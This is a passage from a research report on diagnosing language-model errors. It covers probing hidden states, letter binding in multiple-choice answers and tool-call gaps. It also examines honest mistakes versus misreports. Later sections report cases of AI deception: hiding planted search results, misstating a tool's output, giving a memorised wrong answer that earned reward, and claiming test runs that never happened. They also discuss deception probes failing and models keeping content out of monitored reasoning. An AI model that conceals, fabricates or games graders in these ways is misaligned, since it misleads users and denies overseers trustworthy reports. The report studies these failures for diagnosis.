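For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Drawing more samples would not be a practical way to get these answers from the model.

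Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. By the researchers' counts, the models gave well over 100 different wrong answers to the average question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first. The researchers also kept the test questions out of the probe's training data. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise K just by detecting which questions are easy.

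Another possible explanation is that the probe partly learned what a database entry looks like. The right answers used in training matched the wording of a database exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes odd answers more likely. The answers that the researchers added by hand also came from that database.

The probe was also much less effective at choosing answers. Selecting the sample it scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe picked a right answer only about half the time when one was available. For a single error, a probe this unreliable is weak evidence that the model had the right answer.

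### Checking the output scores first

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores, where it can be read without a probe. In the small model that answered YES to every logic question, for example, the difference between the YES and NO logits separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO to a value chosen on other types of logic problem raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

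The comparison helps to locate the fault. If the output scores rank the answers well but the model's replies don't, the model probably has a constant bias, and shifting the cut-off should help. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output scores. If neither the scores nor the probe ranks them well, there is no evidence that the model had the answer. The researchers found this on long paths in a task about following directions on a grid, where AUROC was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe.

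For a single error, the investigator can estimate the model's usual bias from other questions. Suppose the model scores letter A 0.5 logits above letter B on the doctor's question, but scores A 2 logits higher on average over many questions in which A and B are equally often right. Relative to that bias, the model favoured B by 1.5 logits. If B is nitrofurantoin, a slip becomes a plausible explanation.

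A model can also fail to put its answer in the expected form. The larger model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 replies, and its accuracy was 84.8%. When the researchers made it choose between the two tokens, its accuracy rose to 94.3%. In some such cases the grader is at fault rather than the model, as when the parser in Basu and colleagues' study missed correct warnings.

### From the right option to the wrong letter

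Multiple-choice questions add a step that researchers call binding, in which the model turns its chosen option into a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this step in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, using four-option school science questions.

They trained probes to identify the winning option at several token positions. At the line break after the last option, the probes could do this from the middle layers. At the next words, "Answer: (", they could do it reliably only in late layers. They then shuffled the letters, kept the options in order, and reused the probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, the late-layer probes identified the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and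 bind it to a letter later.

Patching supports only the second half of this account. The researchers took the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and copied it from one run into another. At the opening bracket, just before the answer, this fully restored the original letter's score. At the line break it had almost no effect, although a probe could read the winner there. The early choice may reach the output through other token positions or parts of the hidden state that the patch did not change, or the model may not use the signal the probe found.

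The two stages also overlap. After each option, one direction in the hidden state tracks whether that option is right. In a test on Llama that moved the letters to different options, copying this direction between options with the same letter restored 87% of the original letter's score, while copying it between options with the same content restored none of it. So the model already partly ties its judgement of each option to the letter while it reads the list.

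Binding can fail in at least two ways after the model has chosen correctly. A general preference for the letter A may outweigh the choice, as in the example with the 2-logit bias. The model may also confuse position with alphabetical order. If the options are labeled C, A, D and B in that order, a model that has chosen the second option should write A but might write B, because the second option is usually labeled B. Wong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's hidden states mix the two kinds of order, which makes this mistake plausible. But their study treats the right option and the model's choice as the same thing, so it doesn't measure how often binding fails.

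An investigator can test for a binding failure by swapping the letters of amoxicillin and nitrofurantoin without moving the drugs:

- If the model still picks amoxicillin, under its new letter, the preference is for the drug, and binding is probably not at fault.
- If the model writes the same letter as before, which now stands for nitrofurantoin, the answer followed the letter. That fits a slip, but it also fits a model that had no idea and always guesses A.

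Asking for the drug's name instead of a letter can help distinguish a slip from a guess. If the model consistently names nitrofurantoin, the letters were probably the problem, though a model may work differently when it has to write out a name.

### One probe for the answer, another for the choice

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. If the first predicts nitrofurantoin and the second predicts amoxicillin, the hidden states support both answers.

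On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B chose the right option 58.8% of the time, and the answer probe identified it 80.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap. On most tests of factual knowledge, the gap was close to zero, so a trained probe doesn't automatically do better than the model.

The probe and Qwen agreed on 61.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. Given that and their average accuracies, the probe must have been right on between 52% and 72% of the questions Qwen got wrong. Random guessing among the three remaining options would be right on 33%. Many of Qwen's errors may therefore be slips, but the investigator can't tell which ones from the averages.

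The largest gap was on the age questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, where the probe's accuracy was 29.3 points higher than Llama's. Some of that advantage probably came from the labelled examples used to train the probe. In about half of BBQ's questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. The probes had learned from their labels how often this option was right, and Llama had no such training. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%.

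Park and colleagues also changed the hidden states so that the choice probe's scores matched the answer probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. The answer probe therefore contains useful information, but the edit may be adding what the probe learned from its labels rather than using information the model already had. Most probes also transferred poorly to other sets of questions. One exception was the transfer from TruthfulQA to the BBQ questions about age, which use different option labels, so those probes had learned something more general than a preference for certain letters.

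### Does another wording bring out the answer?

Researchers can also look for the right answer in the model's behavior. Simhi and colleagues distinguished errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowledge. They counted a fact as known if the model gave it in all six attempts under a neutral prompt, then asked about the known facts again under different prompts. One prompt told the model to be factual and precise, and another included earlier questions with wrong answers.

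The models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong under the new prompts. Gemma 2 9B, for example, changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon" when told to be accurate. A linear classifier on the hidden states sorted responses into correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge with about 50% to 70% accuracy. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing, but too low to establish the cause of a single error.

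Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a looser test. They count knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the knowledge is accessible. If none of these variations produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a "confabulation". Labels based on about ten paraphrases mostly agreed with labels based on 30.

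More attempts can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. For the same reason, they treat the labels as diagnostics rather than properties of the model. The labels also depend on the instructions. Confabulations made up 36% of errors when the prompts asked only for an answer, but 4% when one of the prompts also allowed the model to say "I don't know".

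One right answer is weak evidence that a model had the answer. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. A model with a 17% chance of being right on each attempt would almost never pass Simhi and colleagues' test, which requires six right answers out of six. About a third of the time it would get all six wrong and be classed as ignorant. Kim and colleagues' test is unsuitable for the doctor's multiple-choice question, because a model guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

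*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that failures to recall stored facts are common in stronger models too. These failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. The leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

All three studies concern facts learned in training, but an investigator can apply the same idea to a record by rewording the doctor's question. If the model then recommends nitrofurantoin, it can reach the right answer from this record. But the reworded prompt produces different hidden states, so the model may have registered the allergy only in the second run. The result therefore can't establish that the first answer was a slip.

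### Tools that a model needs but doesn't call

A similar gap appears when a model has to decide whether to use a calculator or a search engine. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it.

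The models' decisions disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B called the calculator for only 26% of the problems that required it. Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake and mostly called it when it didn't need to. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a tool was necessary and another to detect whether the model would call it. They found that, in most of the mismatches, the first probe was right and the model's action was wrong. They conclude that models often recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it.

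The standard is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. It can therefore be reasonable to skip a "necessary" tool. The probe may also detect the type of problem rather than the model's awareness of its limits. Long multiplications are harder than short additions, and a probe trained on the model's past failures can learn which types the model tends to get wrong. The probes were less accurate on factual questions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the wording of those questions reveals less about how hard they are.

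They also made the models follow the probe, calling a tool when it predicted they needed one and answering directly when it didn't. Mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining mismatches are the probe's errors, since the models did whatever it predicted. For Qwen, most of the improvement didn't require a probe. Only about 14% of the arithmetic problems required the calculator, so never calling it would have reduced mismatches to about 14%. For Llama, never calling it would have left mismatches at about 41%, so the probe helped much more.

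In this report's terms, a missed tool call is closer to a reliance failure than to a slip, because the model may represent that a problem is hard without ever deciding to call the calculator.

### Did the model know, or did the probe work it out?

The central objection to all the probing evidence is that the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the answer. A hidden state contains a lot of information about the prompt, and the probe learns from labels how that information relates to the right answer. A successful probe may therefore show only that the answer can be worked out from the model's state, not that the model knew it.

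*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that separate probes could read both the model's output and the correct result from the same hidden states, even when the two differed. The model may have computed the correct result and then failed to output it. But a probe could also succeed if the model never did the addition. If the problem is 347 + 512 and the hidden state represents the size of each number, the probe can predict the first digit of the sum by adding the two sizes itself.

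Defenders of probing can reply that a linear probe is too simple to compute much by itself. It can't check a logical argument from the raw words, so if it succeeds, the model must have done most of the computation. This reply is good for hard problems but weaker when the answer follows from one or two facts, as in the allergy case.

Classifiers that use only the text show how much can be predicted from the wording alone. In the logic study, a measure of word overlap had an AUROC of 0.759 and a separate text encoder 0.642, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The probe also scored 0.897 when the wrong conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the right ones. In *Structured but Silent*, probes beat both sentence embeddings and word counts on misleading requests. For open-ended answers, however, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that ten simple features of the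 visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states.

Another useful control is to test the probe on new kinds of problem. The logic study trained it on 29 argument structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 30. A probe that had memorised the patterns of particular arguments would have failed.

Researchers can also train a probe on a different model's hidden states. On the same logic questions, a probe on Phi-3.5 predicted validity with an AUROC of 0.990, better than the probe on the smaller model that always answered YES. A probe can therefore find the right answer without any access to the model that made the error. The smaller model didn't necessarily lack the answer, though, since both models may have worked it out.

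*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this control to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions. Among questions that only one model answered correctly, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Hidden states therefore contain some information specific to the model, but much of a probe's success can come from general features of the question.

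### When a slip looks like a reliance failure

The objection matters most when the investigator must choose between a slip and a reliance failure. Suppose that, in the probe's training records, nitrofurantoin is the right drug for every patient with a penicillin allergy and amoxicillin is right for everyone else. A probe for the allergy and a probe for the right drug then have identical labels, so they are the same probe. A high reading in the failed run can't show whether the model chose nitrofurantoin and wrote the wrong letter, or registered the allergy and never used it.

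The investigator can separate the labels by including patients who need nitrofurantoin for reasons other than an allergy. For example, the investigator could train the probe only on records without allergies, including those of patients whose bacteria resist amoxicillin. If the probe then detects "nitrofurantoin" in the allergy case, it is probably detecting something closer to a choice of drug than to the allergy itself. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the model might represent the choice differently in the two situations.

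Even a sound probe for the drug may detect an option that the model considered and rejected. Park and colleagues' two probes show that hidden states can support the right and wrong answers at the same time, in which case the model may not have settled on either. A slip is a more likely explanation if changing only the letters or the answer format corrects the error, and if patching shows that the choice of drug was intact until the model had to produce a letter. Without such evidence, the investigator should record only that the right answer was decodable and that the model gave another, and leave open whether the model slipped or failed to use the information it had.

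## Was the wrong answer an honest mistake or a misreport?

Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but the assistant recommends amoxicillin and says the record lists no drug allergies. This is an honest mistake if the model never registered the allergy. If the model did register it, the answer is a misreport, and the hospital has reason to doubt other things the assistant has told its doctors.

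### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Their example is a football referee who must rely on the linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but this time they wrongly report an offside. A referee who repeats their report is honest but not truthful, and nobody in that position could have done better.

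A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but wrongly believes they took bribes. When they report that a goal was onside, the referee discounts the report and rules it offside. This call is also honest and false, but the referee had all the information needed to get it right. The doctor's assistant would be in the same position if it made an honest mistake about the allergy.

Formally, an answer y to a question about a fact Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

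P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible value ŷ

where o is what the agent observes and P stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, however uncertain. A model that put the chance of an allergy at 49% could honestly say "no allergies", although the doctor would want to hear about the doubt. The definition also covers only direct answers to questions, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that recommends amoxicillin and simply leaves the allergy out.

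Friedl and colleagues also assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. This excludes perception failures, which are a common kind of honest mistake for a language model, so an investigator has to test perception separately.

### Why correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

Developers can't easily reward honesty, because they can't observe a model's beliefs directly. They can reward true answers, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. But people can't always tell which answers are true, and this creates a problem for what the agent learns from them.

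Suppose graders check the assistant's answers about patient records but read only the first page of each. When an allergy appears only on page two, they mark "no allergies" as correct. A capable model can learn this pattern and earn more reward by giving the answer the graders believe. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, and prove that every agent that fully maximises the training reward becomes one if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Random grading errors need not have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

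The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only in later situations where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that judges agents by their behavior, and has no preference among equally capable ones, may produce either.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and real training methods may make one kind of agent more likely than another. It also doesn't cover methods that use a model's hidden states as feedback, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. The proofs assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Some of them also assume that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, which isn't true of an assistant whose advice a doctor follows.

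The result means that a long run of correct answers on questions the graders could check is weak evidence of honesty on questions they couldn't. An investigator may still be able to diagnose a single false statement, because they already know what the record contains and can compare the statement with other evidence of what the model represented.

### Comparing a statement with an elicited belief

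One source of such evidence is the model's answer to a neutral question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first gives a model a prompt designed to encourage a lie, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. A second model identifies the position each reply takes, and software compares the positions. The benchmark counts the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, it counts the model as having no belief about the fact.

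Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on 904 MASK prompts, the model was honest less often than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt (the developer's instructions) called for it. In its written reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but described the request as low-harm. Whether this deceives anyone depends on the setting, since a user who asked for a conspiracy story would not be misled.

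In the doctor's case, the investigator could give the model the same record in a fresh session and ask three times whether the patient has any allergies. If it names penicillin each time, it can evidently find the line. But the direct question, like any reworded prompt, may lead the model to register a line it missed the first time. The original answer and the new one would then contradict each other even though neither was a lie.

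MASK has the same weakness in the category closest to this case. In this category, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. The benchmark includes no belief questions there because the model has already received the facts, so a model that failed to register one of them could count as lying.

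The three neutral questions don't always settle what a model believes either. If the model names penicillin 80% of the time and denies any allergy otherwise, all three answers will agree only 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). If the test treats any disagreement as inconsistency, it would find no belief in the other 48% of trials. The elicited belief is also just another statement by the model, so an evaluation simulator would pass the test by giving the same false answer with and without pressure.

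### Probes for deception

A probe trained to detect deception could avoid relying on what the model says, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes uneven results. Early probes, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. In later work, other researchers trained four models further by rewarding correct answers, and the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376, worse than chance.

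One cause is training on labels that always match, which would also make the probes for the allergy and the right drug the same probe. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. A probe trained only on such cases may learn to detect the upcoming answer instead of the true one, and will then be wrong whenever the model lies. In experiments that randomised the codes the model used for its answers, probes trained only on compliant cases scored near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000, which shows that the hidden states still contained the truth and the first probes had learned to detect something else.

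A probe's performance also depends on its training prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. An investigator should still avoid testing for an omission with a probe trained on invented facts.

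A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many misreports when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and with it set to 1%, the probe detected 18.9%.

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's false statements are misreports, and that these rates apply to them. At the 2% setting, an alarm would be right about 60% of the time:

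0.05 × 0.568 / (0.05 × 0.568 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.60

At the stricter 1% setting, a flag would be right only about half the time, because that setting removes a larger share of true detections than of false alarms. If the probe doesn't flag the answer at the 2% setting, the chance of a misreport falls from 5% to about 2.3%, which doesn't rule one out. The true figures could be worse, because the investigator needs to distinguish misreports from honest mistakes, and honest mistakes may set off the probe more often than neutral turns do.

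*AgentDecept* also probed a different model from the one that acted as the agent. It replayed a Gemini agent's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's hidden states. The result shows that a second model's hidden states can register falsification in a transcript, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the false statement.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate monitoring model did. It also did better than the agent's own report. The paper separately tested whether probes could detect if an answer given under pressure matched the model's belief. It took that belief from the model's answers to other questions, so the labels in this second test have the same weakness as MASK's.

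### The search results that Claude left out

Researchers can also investigate a single statement using the features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. They name each feature after the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an investigation that used about three million features.

During training, an automated auditor (a model that invents test situations) tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. When the snapshot searched the web for recent interpretability research, the auditor returned invented news reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The user couldn't see these results. The snapshot told the user that, "looking at recent developments", the field was making progress, and summarized it from what it had learned in training.

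Anthropic suspected that the cause was training against prompt injections, which are texts planted in a model's input to manipulate it. A feature for prompt injections was active on the invented reports. Before the reply, two other features were active, one for ignoring prompt injections and one that Anthropic labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic inferred that the model had recognised the reports as planted and internally represented its silence about them as concealment.

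Anthropic also had the model continue the transcript as the user or as the author of a document analysing the conversation. In these continuations, the model often identified the reports as a test or an attack. In 12 of 30 sampled analyses, it also noted that the reply could be uncooperative or deceptive.

The evidence for the first inference is good. The inference fits the model's training, and Anthropic saw the same pattern elsewhere, including in a transcript where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. The evidence of concealment is weaker. The invented reports described a quiet closure and a leaked recording, so a feature for holding back thoughts might have responded to that subject matter rather than to concealment by the model. Anthropic also found that a feature for fraud and deception fired during harmless role-play, such as practice for call-centre staff.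 The sampled analyses show that the model could recognise the omission when it read the finished conversation, but it may not have recognised it while writing the reply. Anthropic does not report testing whether suppressing these features would have changed the reply.

The reply was also only partly a misreport. If the model treated the news as fake, its summary of the field may have matched what it represented as true. But the reply misleadingly implied that the summary came from the search.

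### A wrong claim about a tool

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and a tool that returned 492 as the answer. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was trying to mislead the user. A causal method suggested another explanation.

Anthropic computed an attribution graph, which traces how features at earlier tokens and layers contribute to an output. The graph showed two competing routes. One started from a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. The other, which determined the output, started from a feature for "ends in 91" at the user's question, where the model had already worked out the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive.

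After the model wrote 491, however, features for deception and mistakes became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe hidden states in words. The oracle described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". Anthropic inferred that the model had registered the discrepancy only after making the claim.

The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but it doesn't rule out an intent to mislead. A model that intended to misreport the tool's result would also need the number 491, and could retrieve it the same way. The timing of the features is better evidence for Anthropic's account. Another test would be to tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If it still made the same claim, an attempt to mislead would be less likely.

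If Anthropic's account is right, the model wrote 491 by mistake. It then left the claim uncorrected while its hidden states represented the claim as false, which is closer to a misreport. Investigators should therefore record which tokens each piece of evidence comes from.

### Working out 24 and answering 48

Another case from the training of Claude Opus 4.6 involved no concealment. The model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and switched between the two numbers many times. Its final reply showed a calculation that gave 24, followed by a boxed answer of 48. The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for 48.

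Anthropic traced the final 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. An activation oracle applied to the same part of the text described a familiar geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorized a wrong answer that conflicted with its calculation. Anthropic often saw the same behavior on other problems with wrong answer keys.

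This is unusually strong evidence about a single error, because the investigators knew about the faulty key and the right answer appears in the written reasoning. Repetition may have contributed, since each 48 the model wrote became part of its input and could have made the next one more likely. Anthropic could test this by deleting the earlier 48s and letting the model continue. Whether or not repetition contributed, the error was a reporting failure, and it is much more likely to have been a slip than an attempt to deceive because the reply openly contradicts itself.

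### The test run that never happened

The Mythos 5.1 card describes a later case in which an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It told the user that, "in my runs", the second strategy won decisively. The session had no tool for running code, so it had not run either one.

Anthropic examined the model's hidden states with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into a written explanation. According to the explanations at the false claim, the model had never run the simulation and was inventing an account of the experiment. Anthropic inferred that the model internally represented the result as fabricated. In June, Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, whose internal states indicated awareness that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

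The missing tool already shows that the claim was false. The explanations matter only for deciding whether it was a misreport, and the autoencoder that produced them can make mistakes. The hidden state may have encoded only that the session had no code tool, and the autoencoder may have wrongly described this as fabrication. A useful control would be a similar session in which the model did run the simulation. If the explanations still mentioned invented results, they would be poor evidence of a misreport. The case also came from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, so it can't show how common such misreports are.

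### Can written reasoning settle the matter?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the assistant mentions the penicillin allergy in its reasoning but replies that there are no allergies, the investigator has good evidence of a misreport, even without access to hidden states. The case is harder when the trace (the written reasoning from one run) never mentions the allergy.

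Developers and critics disagree about how much such a trace shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it does next. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that monitoring the text misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

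*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a model's written reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the answer through that reasoning, and unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer directly. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

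*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this kind of test to open-weight models and collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The reasoning omitted the hint in about one case in eight, so a trace that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. The 55.4% figure needs more careful interpretation because the study counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it. A short final answer also leaves out most of what the reasoning contains, usually without any intent to hide it.

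The result also depends on the grading method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one method of classifying the reasoning rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while another rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

A more basic problem is that some answers would have changed without the hint. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 5% of the time without a hint and 20% of the time with one. Up to a quarter of the errors made with the hint might have happened anyway. In those cases, the model's reasoning may be complete even though it doesn't mention the hint.

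Some models can also keep specific things out of their reasoning when instructed to. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to follow simple rules in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, while it answered difficult questions. Mythos 5.1 followed these rules more successfully than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Following an instruction is different from hiding something unprompted, but the result is another reason not to treat a reasoning trace with no sign of misreporting as proof of an honest mistake.

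### One trace is one sample

Because of sampling, a model can write different reasoning each time, so the trace behind an error may be unusual. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting reasoning requires resampling it. A hint might change how the model frames a question at the start, or it might add a small bias at every step without showing up in any sentence. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by cutting the trace at different points, generating many continuations from each point and comparing the final answers.

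Suppose the assistant's reasoning contains the sentence "The record shows no relevant allergies." The investigator can cut the reasoning just before that sentence and generate 100 continuations. If 90% of the continuations that make the same claim recommend amoxicillin, and 85% of the others do too, the sentence made little difference. If only 20% of the others do, the recommendation depended heavily on the sentence.

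*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of sentences in a similar way. According to the paper, estimates become unreliable when few of the new sentences, for example fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original. If the true rate of amoxicillin recommendations is 60%, an estimate from ten continuations will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for an estimate from 100. A model that writes nearly the same sentence every time may need hundreds of continuations to produce enough alternatives.

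The investigator can also sample new replies to the original prompt. If 95 of 100 mention the allergy, the original denial was a rare outcome, and a stable tendency to hide allergies probably doesn't explain it. If nearly all deny the allergy, the investigator still needs a probe or another test of the hidden states to determine whether the model hides the allergy or consistently fails to register it.

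### Asking the model afterwards

If a doctor asks the assistant why it said there were no allergies, the model processes the conversation again with the new question at the end, and its explanation may differ from what caused the first reply. The question also draws attention to the allergy, so the model could apologize with "I overlooked the penicillin allergy" whether the original error was a perception failure, a reliance failure or a misreport.

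The geometry case shows that a model's explanation of its answer can be far from the cause, even when the model writes it while still working on the problem. Anthropic traced the answer of 48 to something the model had memorised, but the model wrote that a demon had possessed it.

An investigator can still use a model's explanation to decide what to test. If the assistant says that it followed a hospital guideline, the investigator can delete the guideline and rerun the original prompt. If the reply changes, that would support the explanation. If it stays the same, that would count against the explanation, unless something else in the record was enough to produce the same reply.

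## How can the tests be combined into one diagnosis?

Editing an input, probing and patching each test only one narrow aspect of an error. To identify the cause from the results, an investigator needs a rule for which test to run first and how each result affects the next test. Vo and colleagues devised such a rule, called an attribution tree, for vision-language models that answer factual questions about people, places and species in images.

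### A tree of four decisions

Take a photograph of Tom Cruise and the question "What year was this actor born?" The tree splits the model's possible failures with four decisions:

1. **Does the model recognise the actor?** The researchers ask whether the person in the image is Tom Cruise, then ask the same about three other celebrities. To pass, the model must say yes to the true name and no to all three distractors. A model that guessed at random would pass one time in 16.
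2. **If not, was the image too poor?** The photographs were mostly clear, so the researchers created this failure themselves. They took images that the model recognised and added blur, noise and compression in up to four steps, until it stopped saying yes to the true name.
3. **If the model recognises the actor, is its answer right?** A second language model grades answers that don't exactly match the reference.
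4. **If the answer is wrong, does naming the actor help?** The researchers ask "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now gets it right, they call the fact unrecallable. If not, they call it unknown.

These decisions lead to five outcomes. Let r be the probability that the model recognises the entity. If it doesn't, d is the probability that the image is too degraded. If it does, s is the probability that the answer is right, and f is the probability that a wrong answer is due to an unknown fact. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities on the branches that lead to it.

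| Outcome | Probability | Closest match among the causes above |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | (1 − r) × d | Perception failure |
| Unknown entity | (1 − r) × (1 − d) | Perception failure or missing background knowledge |
| Success | r × s | None |
| Unknown fact | r × (1 − s) × f | Missing background knowledge |
| Unrecallable fact | r × (1 − s) × (1 − f) | Between perception and reliance failure |

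Suppose r is 90%, s is 40% and f is 70%. Each branch leading to "unknown fact" is more likely than not, but the probability of that outcome is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 38%.

The tree has no outcome for a reporting failure. If the model settled on the right year but wrote another, the error would count as an unknown or an unrecallable fact, depending on its second answer. Chance can also put errors in the wrong category. If a model samples its answers and has a 30% chance of being right however the question is worded, 30% of its errors will look like unrecallable facts even though naming the actor made no difference.

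### What the tree found in four models

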